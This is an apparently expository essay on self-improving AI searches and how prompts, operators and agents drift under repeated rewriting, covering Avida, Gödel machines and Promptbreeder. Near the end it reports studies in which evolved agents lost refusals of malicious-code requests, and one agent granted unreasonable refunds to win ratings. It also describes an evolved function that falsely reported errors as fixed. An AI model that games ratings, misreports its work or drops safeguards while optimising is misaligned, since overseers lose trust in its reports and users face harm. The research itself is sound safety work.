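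### Mutation rates that evolve too low

Researchers in evolutionary computation found that selection is short-sighted long before language models existed. The simplest editable improver is a single number, a mutation rate that offspring inherit and that can itself mutate. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) tested whether selection finds a good value for this rate. Jeff Clune later worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents.

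The researchers used Avida, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves, make copying errors and compete for space. A program that learns to compute certain logic functions runs faster and so reproduces faster. They first tested 15 fixed mutation rates, with 50 runs of about 15,000 generations at each rate. The best rate was about 4.6 mutations per program per generation. They then let the rate evolve, starting either at about twice that value or at a tiny fraction of it. In both cases it ended up orders of magnitude below the best fixed rate. When it started above the best rate, it fell past it and kept falling.

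Letting the rate evolve greatly reduced final fitness. Its base-10 logarithm averaged 14.45 at the best fixed rate, 4.61 when the rate evolved from a high start, and 1.23 when it evolved from a low one.

The team showed why by putting programs with the best long-term mutation rate in direct competition with otherwise identical programs whose rate was zero, which can never improve. The programs that couldn't mutate drove the others extinct in all 50 runs, in fewer than 40 generations. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and they do their harm at once, while the rare useful ones take time to appear. In the fixed-rate runs, the lowest rate did best for the first 50 generations, and the best long-term rate took the lead only after about 230.

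Adding another level of mutation did not help. In a simpler version of Avida, Clune and colleagues varied how often the mutation rate changed over four orders of magnitude, and the rate always settled at the same value. In the full version, they also let the rate apply to itself, a small case of self-reference, and it still evolved too low. This makes sense because selection on the higher level happens through the same short contests.

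The result depended on the fitness landscape, meaning how fitness changes from one program to similar ones. Where every small step towards a better program also raised fitness, selection found nearly the best mutation rate. When the team added a wide valley, so that fitness had to fall before it could rise, the best rate went up but the evolved rate went down. When they placed one program with the best rate on the far side of the valley, so that it did not have to wait to cross, that rate won 242 of 250 contests against a rate a quarter as high, up from 149.

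Much the same happened in STOP with GPT-3.5, where an improver that changed nothing could be selected and kept. The danger is probably smaller with a strong model, because its rewrites are much less destructive than random copying errors. A mutation-prompt also affects both what changes and how much.

*Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes a simulation of protein evolution by Earl and Deem in which selection favoured larger changes when the environment shifted faster or further. Adding new kinds of questions during a prompt search might also keep operators that make larger changes in use, but nobody has shown this for the systems described so far.

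### A search that can get stuck for ever

Rudolph (2001), in *Self-Adaptive Mutations May Lead to Premature Convergence*, proved that a self-adjusting search can fail even with unlimited time. His search keeps one solution and makes random jumps from it, with longer jumps after a success and shorter ones after a failure. It never accepts a worse solution. If the search is in a region where all solutions are equally good and the only better ones lie across a gap, every failure shortens the next jump and makes crossing the gap less likely.

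Whether the search ever gets across depends on the sum of each jump's chance of success. If the first jump has a 10% chance and each failure halves the next chance, the chances (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on) add up to 20%, so the search has at least an 80% chance of never getting across. With a steady 10% chance, it would have a 99% chance of getting across within 44 jumps. Rudolph showed that, for every jump distribution with independent components, the sum is finite whenever the jumps shrink by a fixed factor after each failure. Producing several offspring per round doesn't change this.

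His remedy is to add an occasional jump whose distribution never changes. The self-adjusting jumps still find nearby optima quickly, and the fixed ones guarantee that the search eventually escapes them. Promptbreeder's zero-order operators are comparable, since they return to the unchanging problem description however narrow the evolved mutation-prompts have become. The proof concerns numbers, though, so it is only an analogy for prompts.

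Self-adjustment can also succeed. Dang and Lehre analysed searches over discrete choices, such as strings of bits, and proved that a population whose members carry their own mutation rates can tune those rates well enough to finish substantially faster. Having a population seems to be part of what makes this work.

### When a plain population is enough

Lu, Towers and Foerster (2023), in *Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution*, made that last point precise with a toy model. Each individual is a list of numbers, and the first number, x⁰, is its fitness. In each generation, x⁰ grows by x¹, x¹ grows by x², and so on up the list, with random noise added to each. So x¹ is the speed at which fitness improves, x² is the rate at which that speed improves, and each later number plays the same role for the one before it. The program ranks individuals by x⁰ alone, copies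 the top k and discards the rest.

They proved that this selection favours the higher numbers if k is greater than one, but not if k is one. With k = 1, every survivor descends from a single winner, chosen on its present fitness, which a good x² has not had time to affect. That choice eliminates the rival family. With k = 2, two families can survive side by side long enough for the higher numbers to affect x⁰.

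In simulations with 2,048 individuals and k = 2, fitness grew faster with each extra level. When the top number fed back into itself, a simple form of self-reference, fitness grew exponentially. With k = 1, extra levels made almost no difference. For the same reason, the slow operator in the earlier example failed unless some of its carriers were still present when it began to help. The Darwin Gödel Machine also gained very little when it had no archive and each new agent replaced the last.

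Lu, Towers and Foerster chose a very easy test problem, in which a higher number is always better, scores have no noise and improvement never requires passing through lower scores. Clune's team also found that selection works well on such smooth landscapes. When Lu and colleagues moved to predicting the next value of a function, the results were mixed. For one complicated wave, the average error fell from 2.4 with no extra levels to 0.16 with three. For a plain sine wave, two extra levels gave an error of 0.0009 and a third raised it to 0.012. For a straight line, one extra level gave the lowest error of the three settings they report, and each further level raised it.

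### Judging an agent by its descendants

A search can also deliberately delay judging an agent, then judge it by its descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues did this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026) for coding agents that rewrite their own code. They tested Zhang and colleagues' assumption that an agent good at coding is also good at modifying itself, and built a search that relies less on that assumption.

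The name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. The team defines an agent's clade metaproductivity, or CMP, as the score one can expect from the best agent in its clade at the end of the search:

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)]

U is an agent's true score, and the maximum covers a and all its descendants. No one can know this value in the middle of a search, so the program estimates it by pooling the test results so far:

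estimated CMP(a) = tests passed in the clade / tests taken in the clade

Suppose agent A has passed 6 of its 10 tests, and its descendants have passed 10 of 30. Agent B has passed 4 of 10, and its descendants have passed 21 of 30. A search that ranks agents by their own scores puts A first, with 60% against 40%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine pools each agent's results with those of its descendants, which puts B first, with 62.5% against 40%.

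The program draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near that agent's estimate, then picks the agent with the highest draw, which isn't always the one with the highest estimate. The distribution is wide when the agent's clade (the agent and its descendants) has few results, which gives little-tested agents a chance, and it narrows as the budget runs out. The program also tests agents and creates them in separate steps. It adds an agent only while the number of agents is no more than the number of tests so far raised to the power 0.6, which is about 55 agents for 800 tests. Each test is a single task, so the program can quickly stop testing an agent that keeps failing.

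### How badly an agent's own score predicts its descendants

After each run, the team took every agent that had descendants and correlated the number the search had used to judge it with the best score among its descendants. They compared the Huxley and Darwin machines with SICA, an earlier self-improving coding agent that always modifies the best version so far. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean none. The correlations below give more weight to agents with more tests.

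| Method | Basis for judging an agent | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Its own score | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own score | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Results of its clade | 0.778 | 0.626 |

To keep the test fair, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own results and the whole branch containing its best descendant. The clade estimate still predicts much better. Without the extra weighting, its lead shrinks on SWE-bench, to 0.512 against 0.444 and 0.406, but grows on Polyglot.

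I'd expect some of the mismatch to be noise.

A score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about six points near 50% accuracy, and this noise makes it a worse predictor. Pooling a clade's results reduces the noise, so it would probably improve the estimate even if good coders were always good designers. The program also creates more agents in the clades it rates highly, and the best of many agents tends to score higher than the best of a few, so a high rating may help cause the success it predicts.

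### What the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained

All three methods started from the same agent and had a budget of 800 tests. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent solved 40.0%, SICA's best agent 50.0%, the Darwin machine's 53.3% and the Huxley machine's 56.7%. On Polyglot the scores, in the same order, were 20.3%, 25.4%, 27.1% and 30.5%, which fit a set of 59 tasks. The Huxley machine's lead over the Darwin machine is two tasks on each benchmark. SICA ran into repeated errors on SWE-bench after 360 tests.

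The saving in computation is clearer. On SWE-bench, the Huxley machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin machine used 1,231. On Polyglot, the Huxley machine used 347 and the Darwin machine used 2,385. Part of the saving comes from running tests and modifications in parallel, which is unrelated to how the program evaluates parents.

In a longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with 8,000 tests, accuracy with GPT-5 mini rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The team then tried the winning agent on unseen tasks from SWE-bench Lite. It solved 40.1%, up from 34.8% for the starting agent and about the same as the 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent running on the same model. The team's best score on the standard Lite set was 57.3%, slightly above the 56.7% of the leaderboard's top entry, but the two used different models.

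Judging an agent by its descendants has drawbacks. A new agent has no descendants, so its estimate is just its own score. Agents with few tests also look too good when tests run in parallel, because easy tasks finish first. Wang and colleagues saw many agents pass all of their first ten tasks, and the bias faded only after about 50, but 800 tests across 55 agents is an average of only about 15 each. The estimate also averages over descendants, whereas CMP is defined by the best descendant alone, so a clade with one excellent agent and many broken ones will look poor. The team partly corrects for this by giving promising agents more tests. The imp@k measure from the hyperagents work avoids most of these problems by freezing a designer and giving it a fixed number of attempts, but running that for every candidate would take a great deal of compute.

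Descendants' scores also miss whatever the tests miss. Wang and colleagues print part of the code of one agent that had learned to make several modifications in a row. One function in it is supposed to fix errors, but when a module is missing, it writes the message "Would attempt to install Python module", installs nothing and returns a value that means the errors were fixed. That value goes only into a log, so the function probably did little harm, and neither the agent's score nor its clade's provided a basis for removing it.

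### Undoing changes that did not pay

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) studies a learner that has one lifetime and no population, so it can't compare two improvers side by side. The success-story algorithm lets the learner make changes freely, including to how it makes changes, and later removes them if the learner has not earned reward faster since.

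The algorithm keeps a stack, a list in which the newest entry comes off first. The stack holds the old version of everything the learner has changed, along with tags that record the time and the total reward so far. At each checkpoint the algorithm does the following:

1. If the stack has no tag, add one with the present time and total reward, and stop.
2. Otherwise work out the average reward per time step since the newest tag, and since the tag before it (or since the start, if there is none).
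3. If reward has come faster since the newest tag, keep the changes made after it, add a new tag and stop.
4. If not, undo those changes, remove the newest tag and go back to step 1.

In the following made-up history, the learner makes one change after each checkpoint, and the checkpoints come every ten time steps.

| Time | Total reward | Reward per step since the newest tag | Reward per step since the one before | Result |
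|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | No tag yet | No tag yet | Add a tag; the learner makes change A |
| 20 | 30 | 2.00 (since 10) | 1.50 (since 0) | Keep A; the learner makes change B |
| 30 | 45 | 1.50 (since 20) | 1.75 (since 10) | Undo B |
| 30 | 45 | 1.75 (since 10) | 1.50 (since 0) | Keep A; the learner makes change C |
| 40 | 47 | 0.20 (since 30) | 1.23 (since 10) | Undo C |
| 40 | 47 | 1.23 (since 10) | 1.18 (since 0) | Keep A; the learner makes change D |
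| 50 | 48 | 0.10 (since 40) | 0.95 (since 10) | Undo D |
| 50 | 48 | 0.95 (since 10) | 0.96 (since 0) | Undo A; add a tag |

Change A survives three checkpoints, and each time the algorithm credits it with everything that happened after it. A change that earns no reward itself but makes later changes better can therefore survive, provided the rewards arrive before the next checkpoint. The rule can also be unfair, because the learner has only one history and no comparison with what would have happened without A. If the tasks became much harder at time 30, A may still have been useful when the algorithm removed it.

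Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the success-story algorithm on a series of increasingly difficult goals in a maze, using a learner that adjusted the probabilities of its instructions after each success. When the learner carried its learning over from one set of goals to the next, the algorithm cut the total number of steps from 1.82 million to 0.87 million. At the end, 63 changes were still in force, about 6% of the 996 that remained without the algorithm. When the learner started afresh with each set, about 16% as many changes remained with the algorithm as without it. Many of the discarded changes had fitted the learner too closely to an earlier goal.

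In another experiment the learner also controlled its own self-modification. One of its instructions raised the probability of other instructions and of itself. The learner's task was to compute a series of increasingly complicated formulas, which it learned to do. It made about 500,000 self-modifications, of which about 200 were still in force at the end. Its use of the self-modifying instruction rose sharply soon after the start and fell sharply near the end, when there was little left to learn.

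That learner could also influence when its next checkpoint came, through an instruction that postponed both further self-modification and evaluation until a chosen number of rewards had arrived. This is useful when a change needs time to pay off, but it can also delay the removal of a bad change. The team also acknowledges that no change can pass the test in an environment where reward keeps falling whatever the learner does. A language-model agent whose tasks get steadily harder would face much the same problem.

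### Proof before the change

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that judges a rewrite before making it. Its first program contains an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms, statements that the machine takes as given, about its hardware, its own code, its environment and its utility function. A typical utility function is the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life:

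u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

The proof searcher looks for a new piece of code together with a proof of this statement:

u(run the new code now) > u(carry on as before)

The machine runs the new code only after finding this proof. The new code may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. Carrying on as before includes continuing to search, so the proof also shows that rewriting now is better than waiting for some later rewrite. Because u covers the rest of the machine's life, the proof accounts for every later self-modification that this one leads to, so the machine doesn't need a separate judge for the improver, another for the improver's improver, and so on.

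Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may even rewrite its utility function, but only if it can prove that the change is better according to the current function. It can't adopt a new function just because that function would give enormous rewards. This protects the utility function as written, including any mistakes in it. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine rewarded for repeating one simple action as fast as possible might delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher.

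Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits any such machine, because some true statements have no proof from a given set of axioms. The machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove worthwhile, however large. The time needed to search for proofs is a more practical obstacle. Schmidhuber's first proof searcher is optimal in the sense that it takes at most a constant multiple of the time the best proof technique needs. The constant is one divided by the technique's initial probability. For a technique of 20 instructions, each drawn from 50 possibilities, that is 50²⁰, or about 10³⁴. The machine could later replace this searcher with a faster one, but only after proving that the switch is worthwhile.

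For an agent built around a language model, the axioms are a problem too. The effect of a change depends on how billions of weights respond to it and on which tasks come up, and no one has axioms from which that effect can be derived. A better theorem prover would shorten the search for a proof but wouldn't supply the axioms. The older self-modifying systems had to search through huge spaces of low-level code or raw network weights, which Ren and colleagues give as a related reason they didn't scale.

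Wang and colleagues prove that a search that knew every agent's true CMP could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. They assume that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources and that every modification uses the same amount. The theorem applies to the true CMP, so it doesn't establish how closely the pooled test results approximate it.

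Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed version of the condition, with ≥ in place of >. The machine may then make any change that it can prove does not lower the utility. Features that don't affect the utility could therefore drift, even though the machine proves that every change meets the condition.

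## Where drift comes from and when it compounds

In Promptbreeder, features that hardly affected the score drifted, sometimes a long way. This happened mainly in the few-shot runs, where the worked answers affect accuracy much more than the task-prompts do. Fernando and colleagues report that the task-prompts in these runs often "drift into nonsense". In the evolved unit they print for AddSub, an easy arithmetic dataset, the first task-prompt is "The mutant" and the second is "mutant".

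For SVAMP, another set of short word problems, the first task-prompt is a pair of dates, "08-02-2013 - 09-02-2013". The few-shot system still scored 93.7% on SVAMP, compared with 90.2% without worked answers, so the score gave no grounds for rejecting the dates.

Much of the nonsense comes from the search program's own text. "Mutant" presumably comes from the label INSTRUCTION MUTANT, which the program adds to its requests. The second SVAMP prompt is about the history, impact and current status of a placeholder, and one of the seed mutation-prompts has almost the same wording. A task-prompt for finding a word's first letter nearly repeats the heading that one operator puts above its list of prompts. The program also put random strings of about 50 characters in front of prompts when a run got stuck, so some of the noise was deliberate.

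The units printed for the six maths datasets come from different points in their runs. Those after 610 and 1,400 mutations have sensible prompts, and the one after 1,010 has a sensible prompt followed by "1, 2, 3, 4". The three latest, after 1,600, 2,010 and 2,400 mutations, all have nonsensical prompts. This fits drift accumulating gradually, but six units on six different tasks are weak evidence.

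Fernando and colleagues also warn about unconstrained recursion in general. When they fed a model's output back to it with no other context, the process either diverged or got "stuck in an attractor", meaning a text or group of texts that the rewriting keeps returning to. Higher temperatures made it easier to escape. Fernando and colleagues give no measurements, but divergence lets drift grow, while an attractor limits it.

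### Why repeated rewriting has a destination

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied a chain of learners in which each one picks up a language from examples that the previous learner produced. All the learners share a prior, P(h), which is the probability they give to each possible language h before hearing any examples. After hearing examples d, a learner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

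P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

The learner then picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities and produces examples for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, as the chain gets longer, the chance that a learner picks a given language approaches that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner heard.

The main step of the proof is short. Suppose that one learner's language already follows the prior. The examples then have overall probabilities P(d), and the next learner picks language h with probability

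Σ P(h | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(h)

where the sums run over all possible sets of examples. The prior therefore reproduces itself. Other starting points approach it as long as the chain can't get trapped in one language or in a strict rotation. Intuitively, the first examples are a single piece of evidence, while the prior has an effect at every step.

In a made-up case with two languages, A and B, a learner who hears A acquires B by mistake 10% of the time, and one who hears B acquires A 30% of the time. In the long run, 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3) = 75% of learners speak A. The influence of the starting language shrinks by a factor of 0.6 per generation, so it is nearly gone after ten generations. If both error rates were 100 times smaller, the long-run share would still be 75%, but the starting language's influence would take about 170 generations to fall by half. More faithful copying slows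 this kind of drift but doesn't change where it ends.

The same reasoning suggests that a chain of rewritten prompts will move towards whatever the model tends to write, although a language model isn't literally a Bayesian learner. The proof requires every learner to have the same prior and the same way of learning. Hyper-mutation breaks this condition, because each new mutation-prompt changes how the model rewrites the task-prompt.

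The task-prompt and mutation-prompt together still follow a fixed rule if the frozen model, its temperature and the hyper-mutation prompt H stay the same. Prompts have a maximum length, so the number of possible pairs is finite, and without selection the pair should also settle into a long-run pattern. Drift therefore can't speed up for ever. But there are so many possible pairs that we can infer very little from this about the first 30 generations, or even the first 1,000.

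The chain can also enter a state it never leaves. Griffiths and Kalish call such states "sinks". The STOP improver that returned its input unchanged was an example of a sink.

### Attractors in chains of text and code

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, tested how text changes as language models pass it along. Each chain started with a human-written text and consisted of 50 successive rewrites under the same instruction, which was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The team used six models and 20 starting texts, with five chains for every combination. They measured each text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

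To locate an attractor, they fitted a straight line to the results:

value after 50 rewrites = I + s × initial value

The attractor is the value that this formula leaves unchanged, I/(1 − s), and its strength is 1 − s. With I = 0.6 and s = 0.25, for example, a text that starts with a positivity of −0.4 would end at 0.5, and one that starts at 0.9 would end at 0.825. Another 50 rewrites would bring both closer to the attractor at 0.8.

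Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition, but the bar is low because any slope between −1 and 1 is enough. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and it quickly fell to near zero. Looser instructions had a stronger pull, with "continue" the strongest and "rephrase" the weakest. GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini made them longer. These models are old, but the instruction's effect matters for any system that rewrites its own instructions, because a looser mutation-prompt may strengthen the pull and a different one may move the attractor.

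Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, ran a similar test on code with newer models. Their programs steer an agent around a grid using only a small set of commands. Each chain ran for 300 mutations, and the team accepted every valid one without scoring it. They counted the distinct programs in each chain and the distinct "skeletons", which are programs with details such as "left" and "right" replaced by placeholders.

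| How the chain changes a program | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement of a part, with no language model | about 270 | about 143 |
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

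The rows with instructions are averages over 30 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The exploratory instruction is unusual. The team ran each of 50 instructions from three starting programs, and 87% of those 150 chains visited fewer than 20 skeletons. One chain spent most of its 300 steps alternating between two programs.

The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs with a single skeleton, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs with 225 skeletons. But the team ran only one chain for each model and instruction.

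Gurkan and colleagues found that instructions with similar meanings could have very different effects, which were hard to predict from the wording. Each chain kept the same instruction throughout, so these results don't show what happens when the instruction changes. But they suggest that a small rewording of a mutation-prompt might turn a search that keeps revisiting the same results into one that explores freely, or the reverse.

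### Does the damage speed up?

Two other studies from 2026 describe the effects of repeated rewriting as compounding. Their numbers show that changes accumulate, but at a slowing rate.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five language models to rewrite sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty of a sentence as to lower it, as judged by another model. One rewrite turned a possible explanation for a finding on a chest X-ray into a definite one.

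In the scientific sentences, most of the shift happened in the first paraphrase. In the medical sentences, it continued at a slower rate after the first. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five, an average of about five points for each later paraphrase. These figures count how many sentences became more certain, not by how much, so they could miss further increases in sentences that had already shifted.

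Belem and colleagues also found that greedy decoding, which always picks the model's most likely next word, made the distortion worse. So the distortion doesn't come from random sampling, and lowering the temperature won't remove it. Prompts designed to preserve certainty reduced the distortion but didn't eliminate it.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields and followed the documents through 20 edits. The edits came in pairs, with the second reversing the first. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger by type of expense and then merge it again. A perfect model would restore the original every time. The table gives the percentage of the document that survived, and the last column shows what would have survived if every pair of edits had done as much proportional damage as the first pair.

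| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | After 20 at the initial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |

All five models did better than the figures in the last column, so the damage slowed. This may be partly because most documents had fewer than ten possible edits, so edits had to repeat, and a later mistake may fall on a passage that is already wrong. Newer models would probably lose less. A short test is still a poor guide to a long run, since GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits and 16 points apart after 20.

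Python was an exception, with 17 of the 19 models keeping the files essentially intact. This is mildly reassuring for agents that rewrite their own Python code, but that code also contains English prompts, which models preserve less well.

### A simple model of drift

In all these chains, the language models could not change their own rewriting instructions. A simple model with arbitrary numbers can illustrate what might happen if they could, but it isn't a finding about any real system.

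Let x be some trait of a prompt, such as its formality, measured as the distance from where it started. In each step, an operator rewrites the prompt and changes x:

x(t) = x(t − 1) + m(t) + e(t)

Here e is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and m is the operator bias. The spread of x is its standard deviation across many independent runs.

If m is always zero, only the noise moves x. The variances of independent steps add up, so after t steps the variance is t and the spread is √t, which is 10 after 100 steps. A constant bias m leaves the spread unchanged but moves the average by m per step, so a bias of 0.1 moves it by 10 in 100 steps.

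Now suppose that each operator inherits its bias from the one before, with a small random change that has a standard deviation of 0.1. A change in m at step 1 affects all 100 steps, while a change at step 100 affects only one. The contribution to the variance of x is therefore

0.01 × (1² + 2² + … + t²) = 0.01 × t(t + 1)(2t + 1)/6 ≈ t³/300

After 100 steps the exact sum is about 3,384. Adding 100 for the ordinary noise gives a variance of 3,484 and a spread of 59. In a long run the t³ term dominates, so the spread grows as t to the power 3/2. Doubling the number of steps then multiplies the spread by about 2.8, compared with 1.4 for a fixed operator. The drift compounds in the sense that it speeds up because the operator causing it is also drifting.

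The effect is hard to see early on. After ten steps the spread is 3.7, slightly above the 3.2 for a fixed operator. The inherited bias contributes as much variance as the ordinary noise when t³/300 = t, which is near step 17. If the operator changed by 0.01 per step instead of 0.1, this would happen near step 173.

### What a reset does

Zero-order hyper-mutation, one of Promptbreeder's nine equally likely operators, discards the old mutation-prompt. In the model, that sets m back to zero with probability 1/9 in each step. The variance V of m then stops growing when

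V = 8/9 × (V + 0.01)

which gives V = 0.08. Since any particular bias lasts only about nine steps, it can't build up for long. In the long run the changing operator adds 1.36 to the variance of x per step, on top of the 1 from ordinary noise. The spread after 100 steps is about 15.

| Steps | Fixed operator, no bias | Inherited bias, no reset | Inherited bias, reset with probability 1/9 |
|---|---|---|---|
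| 10 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 5.5 | 11.2 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 59 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 1,827 | 48 |

With resets, the spread is larger than for a fixed operator, but it again grows in proportion to √t.

Even this overstates the effect in Promptbreeder, because only one of its nine operators, first-order hyper-mutation, makes a new mutation-prompt from the old one. If m changes with probability 1/9 and resets with probability 1/9, the spread after 100 steps is 10.7, almost the same as with a fixed operator. Promptbreeder can also write a new task-prompt from the problem description. If that returns x to zero with probability 1/9 as well, the spread levels off at about 3.

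### What selection does

If the trait affects the score, selection pulls it back towards the value that scores best. Let the pull remove a fraction k of the distance in each step:

x(t) = (1 − k) × x(t − 1) + m(t) + e(t)

If m is constant, the average of x stops drifting when the push m equals the pull of selection, kx, so it settles at m/k. If m is 0.5 and k is 0.1, the trait settles an average of 5 units from its best value, and running the search longer doesn't bring it closer.

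With an inherited m and no reset, x follows m/k with a short delay. The spread of m after t steps is 0.1√t, so the offset keeps growing, but more slowly than without selection. For k = 0.1, the total spread is about 10 after 100 steps and 32 after 1,000. With a fixed, unbiased operator and the same pull, the spread would stay at 2.3. A reset with probability 1/9 also limits the spread to about 3.

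In this model, drift speeds up only if new operators inherit their bias from old ones, the score doesn't hold the trait in place, and nothing resets the operator. If any one of these conditions fails, the spread grows no faster than √t. The earlier example of a mutation prompt that added one more word in each round met all three. Because the operator in that example changed in a constant direction instead of at random, the total grew roughly with the square of the number of rounds.

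### Where real systems differ

A newly written operator comes from the same frozen model as the one it replaces, so the model's general biases will return after every reset. If the model tends to make text sound more certain, resets can stop that tendency from growing but don't remove it.

The simple model also leaves out attractors, so x can drift without limit unless selection pulls it back. In the chains that Gurkan and colleagues studied, the operator itself usually kept the programs within a small region. Mutation-prompts may have attractors too. The most successful one that Promptbreeder evolved was nearly a copy of H, and an operator that has settled into one form no longer adds to the drift. Attractors make compounding less likely than in the model, unless each rewrite of the operator moves the attractor.

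Selection can act on the operator as well as on the trait. In a population, an operator that pushes its prompts too far from what scores well will disappear when those prompts lose. Selection should therefore keep the growing offset smaller in practice for traits that affect the score, but it doesn't limit the offset for other traits.

The size of the changes can drift too. In Promptbreeder, each copy inherits a temperature setting that shifts by up to 0.2, and Fernando and colleagues don't mention resetting it. If every change in that range is equally likely and selection has no effect, the temperature's standard deviation after 30 copies would be about 0.6, which is large for a setting that starts between 1.0 and 2.0.

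The model also assumes many small changes of similar size. Laban and colleagues found "sparse but severe errors" instead. With errors like these, most runs may drift little and a few may go badly wrong, so an average spread would describe neither group well.

Hyperagents come closer than Promptbreeder to meeting the three conditions. Each designer inherits its code from an earlier one, much of that code can change without affecting the score, and no operator regularly writes a new designer from scratch. Their archive partly substitutes for a reset, because the search can return to an early agent. It also keeps lineages short, since 100 iterations spread over many branches may put far fewer than 100 rewrites between the first agent and the last. But a return to an early designer isn't guaranteed, and the search will mostly build on later agents if they score better.

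### A comparison still to be made

None of the experiments described so far compares drift under fixed and evolving operators. Fernando and colleagues ran Promptbreeder with and without hyper-mutation but compared only the scores. *EvoX* (2026) evolves the search strategy, including how it chooses a parent and what kind of change to request, but its stated aim is to "maximize the final best score". The studies of rewriting chains measured changes in the text or code directly but did not let the models change the rewriting instructions.

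Gurkan and colleagues' method would be easy to extend. One group of chains could keep its mutation instruction fixed, a second could rewrite the instruction at every step, and a third could also replace it with a new one in about one step in nine. All three would start from the same program and instruction, use the same frozen model and accept every valid change. Researchers could then measure how far the chains in each group spread apart in traits such as program length.

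If the simple model is roughly right, the variance between chains will grow in proportion to the number of steps when instructions are fixed or regularly replaced, and much faster when they are only rewritten. If attractors dominate, the variance will level off in all three groups. The chains would have to be long, because with the numbers used here the difference between groups is barely visible after ten steps, and it would take longer to appear if instructions changed more slowly.

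## Effects on properties that the score leaves out

Most of the searches described so far score agents only on how well they do their tasks, so they don't favour agents that keep other properties, such as refusing harmful requests. *Harmony Harness* (2026) notes that safety benchmarks test agents that don't change and rarely cover how self-evolution affects safety. A few recent studies do measure this effect, but nearly all keep the designer fixed. They can show drift in the agents it designs, but not whether an editable designer would make the drift worse.

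### A workflow that stopped refusing

AFlow searches over workflows, which can divide a task into several model calls. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, ran it for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, with Qwen2.5-72B as the model. The search began with a workflow that makes a single call and scored workflows only on coding performance. The team then gave the initial workflow and the best evolved one a set of requests for malicious code.

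| Workflow | Requests refused | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Initial, one call | 36.3% | 54.4% |
| Evolved | 5.6% | 83.1% |
| Evolved, with a safety reminder in its last step | 13.1% | 77.5% |

The evolved workflow, which looks harmless, writes three solutions independently and then picks one. Shao and colleagues found that the last step can favour a more detailed solution over a safer one. In one case it chose a draft with working code for contacting an attacker's server over one that only printed messages.

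A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. If each of the three drafts had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the last step always preferred an answer to a refusal, only 4.8% of requests (0.363³) would end in a refusal, which is close to the measured 5.6%. The match may be partly luck, because the team used a low temperature, which would tend to make the drafts for each request alike rather than independent.

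A person who wrote the same workflow by hand would presumably see the same fall in refusals. But searches seem to produce this workflow pattern often, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's search did too. The loss of refusals was a side effect of a feature that probably raised the coding score. The evidence comes from one evolved workflow on one model, which refused only about a third of the requests to begin with, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

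Written memory can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues let an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. The agent refused 99.4% of the malicious requests without these notes, but only 54.4% with them. Telling it to treat the notes as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate to only 66.9%. Hyperagents also leave notes for their descendants, but the experiments on hyperagents didn't measure refusals.

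The change can also be sudden. In a customer service simulation, the share of unsafe answers was stable for dozens of rounds, then jumped by round 60. Shortly before the jump, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. The team tested only ten queries each time, but a jump like this fits poorly with the idea that drift is many small changes adding up.

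### A search that left safety to chance

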